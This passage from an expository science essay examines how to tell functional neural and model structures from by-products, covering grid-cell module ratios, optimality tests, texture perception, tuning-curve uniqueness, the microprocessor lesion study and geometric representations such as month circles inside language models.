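The explanation depends on which pattern the connections amplify most. Let k be the spatial frequency of a pattern on the sheet. Amplification by the graded connections has one broad peak, which slides to a different frequency along the sheet. The fixed connections, of width d, add a ripple proportional to cos(kd − φ), where φ depends on their shape. The ripple has narrow peaks at

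k = (2πm + φ) / d,

where m is a whole number. As the broad peak slides, the highest point of the combined curve stays at one narrow peak, then jumps to the next. Khona and colleagues call this peak selection. Because spacing is inversely proportional to k, the ratio between neighbouring modules is

λₘ / λₘ₊₁ = (m + 1 + φ/2π) / (m + φ/2π).

If φ is zero, the successive ratios are 2, 3/2, 4/3, 5/4 and so on. They do not depend on the widths of the connections or the length of the sheet.

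Four modules that Stensola and colleagues recorded in one animal fit this sequence closely.

| Measured spacing | Ratio to next module | Predicted ratio | Spacing times whole number |
|---|---|---|---|
| 98.4 cm | 1.514 | 1.500 | × 2 = 196.8 cm |
| 65.0 cm | 1.343 | 1.333 | × 3 = 195.0 cm |
| 48.4 cm | 1.247 | 1.250 | × 4 = 193.6 cm |
| 38.8 cm | – | – | × 5 = 194.0 cm |

In the model, each spacing is a fixed length divided by a whole number, so the values in the last column should be equal, and they differ by less than 2 per cent. If the ratio were constant and the largest and smallest spacings were the same, the middle two would be about 72 and 53 cm, which is clearly wrong for this animal. But the table has only three ratios, and Khona and colleagues chose the value of φ that fitted best. They also report good matches for other animals. Averaged over four modules and all values of φ, the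 predicted ratio is 1.37, and the measured average is about 1.42.

Other mechanisms can produce modules too. Urdapilleta, Si and Treves (2017), in *Selforganization of modular activity of grid cells*, modelled units whose spacing would vary continuously if they worked alone, and found that interactions between them could create modules. *A geometric attractor mechanism for self-organization of entorhinal grid modules* combines gradually widening inhibition with excitation along the cortex, and obtains a constant ratio between the spacings of successive modules. One way to test such theories is to look for abrupt biological changes at module boundaries. In MIT News' *How nature organizes itself, from brain cells to ecosystems*, Khona says their model predicts there might be no gene or cell property that changes abruptly where the spacing does.

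Khona and colleagues contrast their account of how modules form with normative accounts of why they are favoured, but the two kinds of explanation are compatible. Evolution could have preserved the connections that produce modules because modules encode position well. It could also have adjusted the number of modules easily. In the model, this number depends on the widths of the broadest and narrowest connections in the gradient, so changing the width at one end can add a module without new genes to mark its boundaries.

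The theories do conflict over the ratios between modules. The efficiency theory predicts the same ratio for every pair, while peak selection predicts smaller ratios at smaller spacings. If peak selection is right, development explains the individual ratios, and efficiency can explain only why natural selection hasn't eliminated them. In the efficiency theory's simplest version, ratios of 3/2, 4/3 and 5/4 need only about 1 per cent more cells than three equal ratios covering the same range, so there would be little selection pressure to change the sequence.

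Even the division into modules could be a by-product. In the simulations, irregular connections nearly destroyed the lattice in a network with only one set of connections, but adding the broader set restored it. Evolution might have favoured the broader connections because they stabilise each lattice, and the modules could have arisen as a side effect.

Khona and colleagues propose an experiment that might help settle this. If different cells or processes provide the two sets of connections, turning off the fixed set should make the spacing vary continuously. Researchers could then test whether navigation suffers. If it doesn't, that would suggest the jumps have no function in that task. If it does, the result would be harder to interpret, because the lattices might also have become less stable.

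### Disrupting grid cells in animals

Disrupting the lattice can help show whether an animal uses it, regardless of what produces it. Dorrell and Whittington cite a 2018 experiment by Mariana Gil and colleagues as the most precise evidence that path integration depends on grid cells. Gil and colleagues genetically removed NMDA receptors from the retrohippocampal region of mice, which includes the entorhinal cortex. These receptors help synapses change with experience. This disrupted the firing of grid cells but not that of other spatially tuned cells in the medial entorhinal cortex, and the mice were worse at path integration.

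Other evidence is less specific, because damage and disease affect many kinds of cell at once. Dorrell and Whittington note that damage to the medial entorhinal cortex impairs path integration, and that genetic changes used to model Alzheimer's disease in mice disrupt both path integration and grid cells. Gil and colleagues came closer to testing the grid pattern because they removed a receptor instead of the tissue, and checked that the other spatial signals they recorded were still normal.

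But their manipulation did not target a specific type of cell, even though its measured effects were selective. Cells with normal firing maps could still have lost some of their ability to learn or to influence other cells. The affected region was also larger than the medial entorhinal cortex, and other circuits may have adapted to a lasting genetic change. Finally, if grid cells only reflect the result of path integration, damage to the circuit that performs it would disrupt both the lattice and the behaviour.

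Luo and colleagues cite studies in which damage to the hippocampal formation did not consistently impair navigation, and evidence that grid cells are no more important for locating the animal than cells that fire less regularly. These results do not contradict Gil and colleagues, because an animal that can see landmarks may not need path integration. Gil and colleagues' experiment is good evidence that path integration depends on something the missing receptors supported, and grid cells are the leading candidate. It does not show that hexagonal firing is necessary, since the mice might also have struggled if they had lost an irregular code that was equally informative.

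### Telling by-products from functions

The palaeontologist Adolf Seilacher faced a similar problem with V-shaped markings on mollusc shells. Gould and Lewontin report that he concluded most of them had no function. Some clams live buried in sediment, where their colours are invisible. In other cases the markings occur only in abnormal individuals, or vary much more than similar markings that have a clear use. A few species do benefit from their markings. In one flattened clam, they form translucent windows that let light reach the algae living inside.

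The squirrel monkeys' eye stripes vary greatly among healthy animals, which is one of Seilacher's signs of a by-product. But a pattern that hardly varies can be a by-product too, since every dome on rounded arches has spandrels. Variability is therefore stronger evidence that a pattern has no function than consistency is that it has one. Researchers need to find out both whether the system uses the pattern now and whether that use helped to produce or preserve it.

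| Type of pattern | Does the system use it now? | Did its use help to produce it? |
|---|---|---|
| By-product | No | No |
| By-product later put to use | Yes | No, although use may have refined it |
| Pattern favoured for its function | Yes | Yes |

To test whether a system uses a pattern, researchers should change the pattern while keeping the cells' overall activity as constant as possible and leaving the existing readout in place. A specific error is better evidence of use than a general impairment. For example, if an experimenter could shift the activity of every cell in a grid module as though the animal had moved 10 cm east, an animal that relied on the module should misjudge its position in a predictable direction. Silencing the cells could cause errors even if the animal didn't use the pattern.

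To test whether a pattern developed partly because it is used, researchers need a comparison case where it can't be used that way. Three-eyed frogs are such a case for eye stripes, and untrained networks are one for place-like units. With artificial networks, researchers can also save copies throughout training and check whether the pattern appears before later layers begin to depend on it. They can then repeat the training while preventing those layers from using the pattern. If it develops just as strongly, its use did not produce it. If it appears weakly and becomes sharper only when later layers can use it, training has refined a by-product and put it to use.

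## How can a claim of optimality be tested?

Calling a neuron's tuning optimal means comparing it with all the other tuning the neuron could have had. Researchers have often made this comparison by eye, judging whether a predicted curve looks like a recorded one. Młynarski (2025), in *Origins and objectives of computational diversity in sensory populations*, describes the difficulty as an inverse problem, in which theorists want to infer the selection pressures that shaped a system but can observe only its present state. No test can recover that history, but some can show that a claim of optimality is weaker than it looks.

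### Measuring the degree of optimality

Comparison by eye works badly when a system is near the optimum but not at it, or when a theory has several optima. Młynarski, Hledík and colleagues (2021), in *Statistical analysis and optimality of neural systems*, therefore treat optimality as a matter of degree. They use Bayesian statistics, in which a prior gives the probability of each parameter value before anyone has looked at the data. Let θ stand for a neuron's parameters, such as the shape of its receptive field, and U(θ) for its utility, the score that the neuron should maximise according to the theory. The prior is

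P(θ | β) = exp[βU(θ)] / Z,

where Z makes the probabilities add up to 1. When β is zero, all parameter values are equally likely, as if utility made no difference. As β grows, the probability concentrates on parameters with high utility, until only the optimum remains. For any given average utility, this is the most random distribution possible, so it builds in no other assumption about the neuron.

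For example, suppose a receptive field can take three forms, with utilities of 0, 0.5 and 1. The table gives the probability of each form for three values of β.

| β | Utility 0 | Utility 0.5 | Utility 1 | Normalised utility |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.33 | 0.33 | 0.33 | 0 |
| 1.39 | 0.14 | 0.29 | 0.57 | 0.43 |
| 4.61 | 0.01 | 0.09 | 0.90 | 0.89 |

Normalised utility is the improvement over the chance average, divided by the largest improvement possible. It is 0 for a system no better than chance and 1 for an optimal one. Subtracting the chance average matters most when the optimum is flat, as it is for the ratio between grid modules, because many designs then come close to the maximum.

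If an experimenter records 21 neurons and finds 3 of the first form, 6 of the second and 12 of the third, the proportions match the middle row, so the best estimate of β is 1.39. These recordings are about 20 times more probable with that value than with β = 0, and about 17,000 times more probable than with β = 4.61. The neurons are probably better than chance, but well short of the optimum. Młynarski and colleagues simulate systems with random parameters and calculate the same kind of ratio for each, to find out how often such a result would occur by chance.

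The researchers applied the method to 250 receptive fields from macaque V1. They defined utility as the sparseness of each cell's responses to natural images, which Olshausen and Field had optimised to obtain edge detectors. Because the receptive fields had been measured precisely, the researchers could compare their utilities directly with those of a million random filters. They set a threshold that only 5 per cent of the random filters exceeded. It was exceeded by 204 of the real receptive fields, compared with the 12 or 13 expected by chance.

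The normalised utility of the whole population was 0.69, an average over cells that differed widely. When the researchers allowed for groups of cells with different values of β, the largest group, of 135 cells, scored 0.94. Another 95 cells scored 0.52, and the remaining 20 were no better than chance. The low-scoring cells may serve another purpose, or they may help make the population efficient as a whole without being sparse individually. Młynarski and colleagues present the analysis as a demonstration of the method, not as a conclusion about V1.

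The result would depend on the choice of random filters. If most of them are noise, a receptive field could pass the test just by being smooth and compact, and ordinary development might produce those properties. Random filters as smooth and compact as the real ones would be a harder baseline.

The method can also reject an objective. For 117 ganglion cells from rat retinas, Młynarski and colleagues compared two objectives that might explain how a cell's response depends on recent light. One was predictive coding, in which a cell signals the difference between the current light and the light expected from what came before. The cells' normalised utility for this objective was 0.85. The other was to convey as much as possible about the light at each instant. The estimate of β for this objective was negative, meaning that the cells did worse than random ones. *Bayesian efficient coding* describes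 a similar approach, which derives the best code for each of several measures of error and finds which one most resembles the recorded code.

Many theories also contain a limit or trade-off of unknown strength, and modellers often adjust it by hand until the prediction looks right. Młynarski and colleagues instead estimate it from the data together with β. In the worm *C. elegans*, they tested whether neurons are positioned to minimise the cost of wiring them to muscles and sense organs. They assumed that the cost of a connection grows as a power of its length, and estimated the exponent as 1.6 for muscles and 1.9 for sense organs. Normalised utility exceeded 0.9 for both. This procedure at least shows how uncertain the unknown quantity is. But the researchers warn that the more flexible the utility, the easier it is to find one that a system appears to maximise.

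### From photographs to perception

A modeller has less room to adjust a prediction that comes from the environment alone. *Variance predicts salience in central sensory processing* (Hermundstad, Briguglio and colleagues, 2014) measured how much different features of texture vary in nature and used the results to predict how easily people would see them.

The photographs came from the Okavango Delta in Botswana. The researchers divided them into patches, whitened them and turned each pixel black or white, with equal numbers of each. They then moved a window of 2 × 2 pixels over each patch and counted how often each of the 16 possible patterns appeared. If black counts as −1 and white as +1, the product of two pixels is positive when they match, and the product of all four is positive when an even number are white. Averaging such products over a patch gives nine statistics: four for pairs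 of pixels, four for groups of three and one for all four.

The statistics for horizontal and vertical pairs of pixels varied most from patch to patch, followed by those for diagonal pairs, then the four-pixel statistic, then those for groups of three. Hermundstad and colleagues predicted that people's sensitivity to each statistic would be proportional to its standard deviation across patches.

Passi and colleagues' network relies on the same principle, which is the opposite of whitening. Hermundstad and colleagues argue that whitening suits the optic nerve, where the main limit is the capacity of the output, but that the cortex has to estimate a texture's statistics from a small sample. With 100 independent pairs of pixels, the estimate of a pair statistic has a random error of about 0.1. If the statistic has a standard deviation of 0.3 across natural scenes, the estimate can carry

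½ log₂(1 + 0.3²/0.1²) = 1.66 bits.

A statistic with a standard deviation of 0.03 can carry only 0.06 bits. Amplifying the weaker signal wouldn't help, because that would amplify the error too. A brain with limited resources should therefore devote more of them to the more variable statistic.

To measure sensitivity, the researchers generated artificial textures that isolated one or two statistics at a time. Four people saw each display for 120 milliseconds and had to find a textured target in random noise, or a noisy target in a texture. Each person made 47,520 judgements. Their sensitivities to the statistics ranked in the same order as the standard deviations from the photographs.

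The researchers scored the match on a scale where 1 means perfect proportionality, using one adjustable factor to convert between the two sets of units. The score was between 0.987 and 0.999, depending on how they had processed the photographs. For pairs of statistics, they compared the shape and tilt of the predicted and measured threshold curves, and the average score was between 0.953 and 0.977.

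These scores overstate how closely the predictions match, because any two lists of positive numbers score fairly well. If the nine sensitivities were 3, 3, 2, 2, 1.5, 1, 1, 1 and 1, a prediction that they were all equal would score 0.91. The shuffling tests are better evidence, because chance would produce a match this close no more than three times in 10,000. The task itself doesn't explain the pattern either, since an ideal observer limited only by sample size would be equally sensitive to all nine statistics.

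In *Efficient coding of natural scene statistics predicts discrimination thresholds for grayscale textures* (2020), Tesileanu, Conte and colleagues made the test harder by adding a grey level between black and white. A 2 × 2 window then has 81 possible patterns, described by 66 independent statistics. From the photographs, they predicted that people would be most sensitive to relations between pairs of pixels, and most thresholds for larger groups were indeed too high to measure reliably. Again using a single scaling factor, they predicted 311 thresholds involving pairs with a median error of about 13 per cent.

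Shuffling the thresholds raised the median error from 0.13 to about 0.24 to 0.31 on the researchers' logarithmic scale. A stricter comparison, which allowed for the similarity of related thresholds, gave 0.16 to 0.22. The theory clearly predicts better than chance, but much of the close fit comes from regularities that a less specific theory could also capture.

Some of the errors were systematic. People detected combinations of statistics slightly better than their thresholds for single statistics implied. In Hermundstad and colleagues' photographs, the four-pixel statistic varied two to six times as much in the positive direction as in the negative one, but people were at most 1.2 times as sensitive in one direction as in the other. The researchers suggest that the brain uses a simple mechanism that responds equally to deviations in either direction. If so, this mechanism limits how closely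 perception can match the environment.

A theory that can predict either more or less sensitivity to variable features is hard to refute unless researchers know which limit applies. *Visual processing of informative multipoint correlations arises primarily in V2* treats the texture results as evidence that sampling is the main limit, because limited output capacity would have produced the reverse order of sensitivity. That inference is reasonable, but because it uses the direction of the effect to identify the limit, the direction is no longer fully independent evidence for the theory. The relative sizes of the thresholds are a better test.

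Tesileanu, Piasini and Balasubramanian (2022) write in *Efficient processing of natural scenes in visual cortex* that the match between perception and natural textures holds in rats as well as humans. In *Rat sensitivity to multipoint statistics is predicted by efficient coding*, Caramellino, Piasini and colleagues (2021) point out that researchers can study the neural mechanism in animals in ways that are impossible in people. Animal experiments could also help to separate the effects of evolution from those of learning, since a visual system that adapted to its surroundings during life could match them just as well as one shaped by natural selection.

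Another test compares cells within a single eye. Młynarski describes a 2023 study by Gupta and colleagues, who recorded from thousands of ganglion cells across the retina. Cells that view the lower part of the visual field receive less light, so noise makes up more of their input. As theory predicts for noisy input, these cells had broad, shallow surrounds, while cells that view the brighter upper part had sharp ones. The change was smooth, with a rapid transition near the horizon. A theory that explains only why surrounds exist would not have predicted this pattern.

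### When tuning curves are unique

Even if a population of neurons is optimal, its individual tuning curves may be arbitrary. Let Z be a table of responses with one row per neuron and one column per stimulus. The products of its columns, ZᵀZ, measure how similar the population's responses to each pair of stimuli are. Rotating the population by a matrix R changes the tuning curves but leaves these similarities as they were:

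(RZ)ᵀ(RZ) = ZᵀRᵀRZ = ZᵀZ.

If a population's responses are rotated, a linear readout can rotate its weights to compensate, and the total squared activity stays the same. If the code's score depends only on linear decoding and total squared activity, an orderly tuning curve is one of many equally good alternatives.

Firing rates cannot be negative, which rules out many of these alternatives. The table shows the responses of two neurons, A and B, to two stimuli before and after a 20° rotation.

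| Code | Responses of A, B to stimulus 1 | Responses of A, B to stimulus 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Distinct curves | 1, 0 | 0, 1 |
| Distinct curves, rotated | 0.94, −0.34 | 0.34, 0.94 |
| Overlapping curves | 0.9, 0.4 | 0.4, 0.9 |
| Overlapping curves, rotated | 0.98, 0.07 | 0.68, 0.71 |

Rotating the distinct curves produces a negative firing rate, which real neurons cannot have, but the overlapping curves stay positive when rotated. Before the rotation, each neuron has a broad preference for one stimulus. Afterwards, B responds almost only to stimulus 2, while A responds strongly to both. The two versions carry the same information and use the same resources, but a physiologist would describe the cells quite differently.

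Dorrell and colleagues proved that sufficiently different tuning curves are unique, and specified how different they must be. Their condition can be pictured on a graph with one axis for each neuron's firing rate and one point for each stimulus. The smallest convex shape that encloses all the points must contain an ellipse centred on the average response and just wide enough to touch zero on every axis. Any such ellipse will do, subject to a technical restriction on where the two shapes touch. If there is one, the only rotations that avoid negative rates are those that reorder the neurons or leave them unchanged. Place cells with little overlap satisfy the condition, but moving their fields closer together can break it.

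The theorem also applies to grid cells. Dorrell and colleagues found that two cells from different modules satisfy the condition unless the spatial frequency of one lattice is close to a whole-number multiple of the other's. The average measured ratio is about 1.4, so each module should have its own cells. If the ratio were 2, a population of cells that mixed the two lattices would be more efficient. The peak selection model allows a ratio of 2 between the two coarsest modules. An animal with that ratio would be a useful test case, because efficiency would not explain why its modules were separate if they remained so.

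The theorem depends on the similarities themselves being unique, which they need not be for networks that merely perform the same task. Neurons disconnected from the output, for example, can change the similarities without affecting performance, so the code's score must also penalise activity or connections. The proof that this makes the best set of similarities unique also requires more neurons than stimuli. The theorem applies to the exact optimum, whereas V1 cells had a normalised utility of 0.69, and it doesn't establish how much tuning can vary among codes that are merely good. The theorem's condition is sufficient for uniqueness, but Dorrell and colleagues only conjecture that it is necessary. Unique tuning curves are also evidence about function only if the modeller has identified the right objective.

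### A processor with a known answer

Researchers can test their experimental methods on a system that people already understand. Jonas and Kording (2017), in *Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?*, chose the MOS 6502, a chip used in early home computers and game consoles of the 1970s and 1980s. Engineers know how its 3,510 transistors form logic gates, how the gates form adders and memory registers, and how these carry out a program's instructions. Using a simulation reconstructed from microscope images, they recorded every transistor while the chip started up *Donkey Kong*, *Space Invaders* and *Pitfall*. They treated the three games as if they were an animal's behaviours.

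They first disabled the transistors one at a time by forcing each to stay on, then checked whether the game reached its first picture. Disabling any one of 1,560 transistors stopped all three games, while disabling any one of another 1,565 stopped none. Another 200 were necessary for two games and 186 for only one. (These published counts add up to one more than the number of transistors.) The 186 belong to general-purpose circuits such as adders, although this test could make them look specialised for *Donkey Kong* or *Space Invaders*. Whether a game needed a transistor before its first picture revealed little about what the transistor did.

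To measure tuning curves, Jonas and Kording counted how often each transistor switched on and plotted this rate against the brightness of the most recently displayed pixel. A few transistors were strongly tuned, some with a single clear peak. None of the five examples they show directly controls the pixel's brightness. Their tuning probably arose because different stages of a game differ both in brightness and in what the processor is doing. An experimenter who could vary brightness independently would have discovered this.

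Jonas and Kording also reduced the activity of all the transistors to six patterns whose weighted sums approximated the recordings. One pattern closely followed the processor's clock, and another followed the signal that switches between reading and writing memory. Both signals are real and important, but finding them doesn't reveal how the chip adds numbers or follows instructions. They chose six patterns because that number was the easiest to interpret, and compared them with 25 known signals. With 150 possible pairs, some good matches are likely even if most of the patterns mean little.

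One analysis tested which regions of the chip had activity that helped to predict activity in other regions. It correctly found that the registers influence the accumulator, which holds the results of calculations, but for *Pitfall* it missed the influence in the other direction. The chip also had rhythms that resembled those of brain regions, although they were side effects of its computations.

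The analogy has limits, several of which Jonas and Kording acknowledge. Brains are noisy, highly parallel and able to compensate for damage, and neurons have far more inputs than transistors do. Brains were also produced by evolution and learning, whereas a small team designed the chip. The lesion result is less surprising given that a processor is built to run any program, and the differences between games are stored in memory, outside the transistors that the researchers damaged. Parts of the brain are more specialised, so damage to them can be more informative.

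The experiments were also cruder than good neuroscience. Nobody played the games, so the researchers could not vary the input and watch the response, and forcing a transistor on is more like overstimulating a neuron than removing it. Jonas and Kording agree that lesions would have been more informative if the chip had repeated a single operation, but reply that it is just as hard to find a behaviour that uses only one function of the brain. Their study can't show how often these methods mislead neuroscientists, but it does show that each method can find real structure in a system without revealing how the system works, even when the recordings are complete and noiseless.

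The table lists the error that each test is best at detecting. Sweeps over design choices, such as those for networks trained to navigate, detect another error, that of mistaking the result of one favourable setting for a general rule.

| Test | Error it catches |
|---|---|
| Compare utility with that of random parameters | Calling a system optimised when chance would do as well |
| Compare several objectives on the same data | Accepting the first objective that fits |
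| Predict responses from measurements of the environment | Adjusting the theory to responses already seen |
| Check whether the tuning curves are unique | Interpreting one of many equally good codes as the only one |
| Try the method on a system with a known answer | Mistaking structure in the recordings for an explanation |

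## Which structures inside language models come from the statistics of text?

Researchers can count how often words occur together in ordinary text and calculate what patterns a system would learn from those counts alone. Several well-known structures inside language models closely match the calculated patterns. This match explains where the structures come from, but it doesn't show that the models use them.

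A language model's input is a sequence of tokens, which are words or parts of words. The model turns each token into a vector, a long list of numbers, and computes a new vector for it at every layer. These vectors are the model's internal activations. Word embedding is an older and simpler method that gives each word a single fixed vector, with similar vectors for words used in similar contexts. Vectors with hundreds of entries can't be plotted directly, so researchers usually plot their first two or three principal components, the directions along which they vary most.

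In such plots, the twelve months form a circle in calendar order. Historical years form an open curve, which ripples when the plot includes more components. Researchers can also recover the latitude and longitude of places with a linear probe, a weighted sum of activations that they fit on some examples and test on others. *Symmetry in language statistics shapes the geometry of model representations* (Karkada, Korchinski and colleagues, 2026) offers one explanation for all three findings.

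### From word counts to waves

The explanation starts with pairs of words. Let Pᵢⱼ be the probability that words i and j occur near each other, and Pᵢ and Pⱼ their individual frequencies. The normalised co-occurrence is

Mᵢⱼ = (Pᵢⱼ − PᵢPⱼ) / ½(Pᵢⱼ + PᵢPⱼ).

This measure of co-occurrence is zero if two words appear together as often as chance predicts, 0.67 if they appear together twice as often, and −0.67 if they do so half as often. These values are close to log(Pᵢⱼ/PᵢPⱼ), whose average is mutual information.

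Earlier work had shown that word2vec, a widely used embedding algorithm, approximately captures the top eigenvectors of the matrix M. An eigenvector is a pattern across words that multiplying by M only rescales, by a factor called the eigenvalue. Each dimension of the embedding holds one eigenvector, scaled by the square root of its eigenvalue, and the dimensions run from the largest eigenvalue to the smallest.

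Four season words are enough to show how a circle arises. Suppose M is 1 between a season and itself, 0.5 between neighbouring seasons and 0.2 between opposite ones. Take the pattern (1, 0, −1, 0) for winter, spring, summer and autumn. Multiplying it by M gives 1 − 0.2 = 0.8 for winter, 0.5 − 0.5 = 0 for spring, −0.8 for summer and 0 for autumn. This is the original pattern times 0.8, so its eigenvalue is 0.8. The pattern (0, 1, 0, −1) has the same eigenvalue. With these two patterns as coordinates, winter is at (1, 0), spring at (0, 1), summer at (−1, 0) and autumn at (0, −1), evenly spaced around a circle. The alternating pattern (1, −1, 1, −1) has an eigenvalue of only 0.2. A fourth pattern, equal for all seasons, disappears when researchers subtract the average vector before plotting.

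The patterns would be the same with other numbers, as long as each entry of M depended only on how far apart two seasons are. Karkada and colleagues call this property translation symmetry. Whenever it holds around a closed loop, the eigenvectors are sine and cosine waves that complete a whole number of cycles. The numbers in M affect only the eigenvalues, which determine the order of the waves.

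For months, the measured co-occurrence falls roughly exponentially with the time between them. Let the year have length 2, so that neighbouring months are 1/6 apart, and let M be proportional to exp(−distance/σ), with contributions from earlier and later years added in. If the loop has many evenly spaced points, a wave with n cycles per year has a variance proportional to

2σ / (1 + σ²π²n²).

With σ = 1, this is 0.184 for one cycle and 0.049 for two, so the first pair of waves has about 3.7 times the variance of the second. With twelve points, the ratio is about 3.5, and the variance divides as follows.

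| Cycles per year | Share of variance |
|---|---|
| 1 | 61% |
| 2 | 17% |
| 3 | 9% |
| 4 | 6% |
| 5 | 5% |
| 6 | 2% |

The slow wave dominates because nearby months have the strongest associations. In a slow wave, a month's neighbours have values similar to its own and reinforce it, while in a fast wave they include both highs and lows, which partly cancel. The size of this advantage depends on σ. For many points, the ratio would be only 1.3 if σ were 0.1, and it cannot exceed 4 for any σ, so the second pair of waves never disappears. In a three-dimensional plot, one of them raises and lowers the circle twice on each lap, bending it into a saddle shape.

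A stretch of history has two ends, so its waves don't have to complete whole cycles, and the slowest two trace an open curve. The faster waves add the ripples to that curve. Linear probes for dates succeed because a weighted sum of these waves can approximate a quantity that rises steadily along the timeline. In the simplest version of the theory, the slowest wave leaves 39 per cent of the variance in position unexplained, the five slowest leave 11 per cent and the ten slowest leave 6 per cent. A successful probe for years therefore doesn't imply that the model has a direction reserved for the year.

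### How well the theory fits

Karkada and colleagues counted word pairs in 3.4 million English Wikipedia articles, about 2.7 billion words, and computed embeddings for the 25,000 most common words. They estimated the exponential curve from the counts rather than from the embeddings, much as Laughlin predicted the fly cell's curve from scans of scenery. The theory correctly predicted the shapes of the month circle and the year curve, and the relative sizes of the waves, but usually not their absolute sizes.

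For word embeddings, this is a weaker test than it seems. The researchers calculated the embeddings directly from the eigenvectors of M, so the waves follow mathematically if M has translation symmetry. The match is mainly evidence that real text has this symmetry. The curve does have kinks at the years of the two world wars, because Wikipedia has so many articles about them. "May" also falls off the circle, because the word is also a verb. The researchers left it out when calculating the components.

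Language models are a harder test, because they learn from much more than pairs of words. When Karkada and colleagues gave Gemma 2 2B, a small Google model, short prompts ending in a month or a year, its activations formed a similar circle for months and a similar curve for years. For 48 US states, they assumed that co-occurrence depends only on the distance between the states' centres, and calculated which slow waves across the map should appear as the first components. They found similar waves in word embeddings, in a Google model that produces vectors for whole passages, and in Gemma. However, they chose the settings for this calculation by eye and set aside Gemma's first component, which separated states with two-token names, such as New York, from the rest.

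Karkada and colleagues cite evidence that language models learn simple correlations between tokens before more complex ones. This would make the models likely to inherit the geometry of word pairs, though no theorem requires it. They also found that when the prompt made clear that "May" was a month, its activation moved closer to the circle from layer to layer. The theory can't explain this movement, because a fixed word vector cannot change with context.

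### Erasing the link between months

Karkada and colleagues tested whether the circle comes only from sentences that mention two months. They simulated removing those sentences by resetting all 144 month-to-month entries of M to the level expected by chance, left the rest of the matrix alone, and computed embeddings with 1,000 dimensions. The months still formed a circle in the right order, and the similarities between their vectors closely matched the original values of the erased entries.

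The information survived in other words. "Ski" occurs more often near "December" than near "August", and "beach" does the opposite. Suppose that each seasonal word i has a peak time tᵢ, and that its probability at time t is

P(i | t) = P(i) [1 + g(t − tᵢ)],

where g is highest at zero and averages zero over the year. The association between any two seasonal words then depends only on the time between their peaks. The whole seasonal vocabulary has translation symmetry, and the months are just twelve members of it.

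The eigenvalue of the yearly wave grows in proportion to the number of seasonal words. Entries of M lie between −2 and 2, so resetting 144 of them can shift an eigenvalue by at most 24, however large the vocabulary is. With enough seasonal words, the yearly wave therefore remains among the strongest patterns. An embedding with far fewer dimensions than words keeps only the strongest patterns, so it restores the circle. An embedding with as many dimensions as words could reproduce the reset entries exactly and lose the circle.

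The researchers checked this explanation with much smaller matrices. The twelve months and ten seasonal words were enough to recover the calendar order, even without the month-to-month entries. The number words from "one" to "seventeen" were not enough to recover it.

This robustness complicates experiments that test whether the circle develops because it serves a function. If a developer filtered every pair of months out of the training text and the circle still appeared, the months' associations with seasonal words such as "ski" and "beach" would explain it just as well.

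### Chords and stars

Other kinds of symmetry should produce other shapes. *Group-Invariant Statistics Determine Embedding Geometry* (Storan, Tolias and Miolane, 2026) presents a more general theory that applies to any group, meaning a set of transformations that can be combined and undone, such as the shifts that move every month forward by the same amount. If none of these transformations changes the co-occurrence matrix, the embedding consists of the group's basic patterns, which are sine and cosine waves for steps around a loop.

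Their musical example uses the 24 major and minor chords in 371 chorales by Bach. One transformation shifts every chord by the same interval, and another swaps major and minor chords. Replacing each entry of M with its average over these transformations still accounted for 82 per cent of the variation in M. None of 2,000 random relabellings of the chords accounted for nearly as much. The theory predicts that major and minor chords lie on interleaved circles, as they did in the leading pair of components. The chords followed the order of the circle of fifths, which musicians use to show how closely keys are related.

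Earlier in 2026, Berdnikov and Liokumovich reported that language models represent 188 stars and constellations on a sphere. If the association between two objects depends only on the angle between them, the theory predicts spherical harmonics, the equivalent of waves on a sphere. There are three of the slowest kind, five of the next slowest and seven of the kind after that. Plotting the slowest three gives a sphere, but the others should also be present.

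Storan and colleagues found these harmonics in activations from Mistral Large 2, a model with 123 billion parameters. The first four components mostly held the slowest harmonics. This group had one extra component because the first largely separated stars from constellations. The next four components held the second kind, and the third kind followed. Five of the seven models examined had the same order. The slowest harmonics in Mistral's activations matched the objects' true positions with an average score of 0.92, where 1 is perfect agreement. When the researchers shuffled the objects, the average score was 0.12.

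The evidence that this geometry comes from text is weaker. In a general sample of Wikipedia, co-occurrence was unrelated to position in the sky. The researchers then examined 24 astronomy books and kept the four in which the two were correlated. Embeddings from those books matched the true positions with a score of 0.55, compared with 0.22 after shuffling, but part of that match comes from having selected the books for the correlation. Simulations suggested that 32 to 64 times as much text of this kind would match the positions as well as Mistral does, and a model of its size could plausibly have been trained on that much. But the researchers used similarities between Mistral's activations in place of word counts. This shows that the activations are roughly symmetric under rotation, but it doesn't show what caused the symmetry.

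### Waves without an oscillation

Wave-like components had already misled neuroscientists. In 2023 M. Shinn described "phantom oscillations", waves that principal component analysis finds in data that contain no oscillations. Dyer and Kording (2023), in *Why the simplest explanation isn’t always the best*, explain that these waves arise when signals are smooth and shifted relative to one another in time or space, as is common in neuroscience.

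*Demixed principal component analysis of neural population data* gives a simple example. Every neuron has the same bell-shaped response z(t), but the experimenters record the neurons in different sessions, so each response is shifted by a small time τᵢ. If aᵢ is the strength of neuron i's response, then

aᵢ z(t + τᵢ) ≈ aᵢ z(t) + aᵢτᵢ z′(t).

The data now contain both the bump z and its slope z′, which is positive while the bump rises and negative while it falls. Larger shifts add the bump's curvature, which changes sign once more than the slope does. The components look like successively faster waves, although each neuron's activity rose and fell only once.

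The mathematics is the same as for the months. If the similarity between two points depends only on their separation, the principal components are waves, or close to waves if the data have ends. In *Physical meaning of principal component analysis for classical lattice systems*, Park (2024) derives the same connection for physical systems on regular lattices. This connection also explains why stripes were the best maps in Sorscher and colleagues' theory of grid cells before they added further constraints.

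The month circle correctly reflects which months are close in time, and the theory predicts it from measured counts. But researchers can easily read too much into the separate waves. For example, a wave with two cycles per year can separate January and July from April and October, and a researcher might label it a feature for extreme or mild weather. The exponential curve produces that wave even if nothing in the text repeats twice a year. Dyer and Kording also warn that very different datasets can have similar principal components, so the shape of a component is weak evidence about the process that produced it.

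### A curve that a model uses

Experiments on the model itself can show whether it uses a curve. *When Models Manipulate Manifolds* (Gurnee, Ameisen and colleagues, 2026) studied how Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku predicts line breaks in fixed-width text. The model receives a list of token numbers, with no visible layout. It has to track how many characters have passed since the last break, infer the line width from earlier lines and work out whether the next word will fit. When the researchers wrapped prose at widths from 15 to 150 characters, the model predicted the breaks reliably by the third line.

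Gurnee and colleagues searched the activations with a learned dictionary, as in sparse coding, and found ten features tuned to the character count. Each was active over a limited range, such as 35 to 55 characters, and overlapped its neighbours. The ranges were wider at higher counts. They compared these features to place cells, which divide up a space in a similar way. The average activations for counts from 1 to 150 lay on a rippled curve, and six dimensions captured 95 per cent of their variance.

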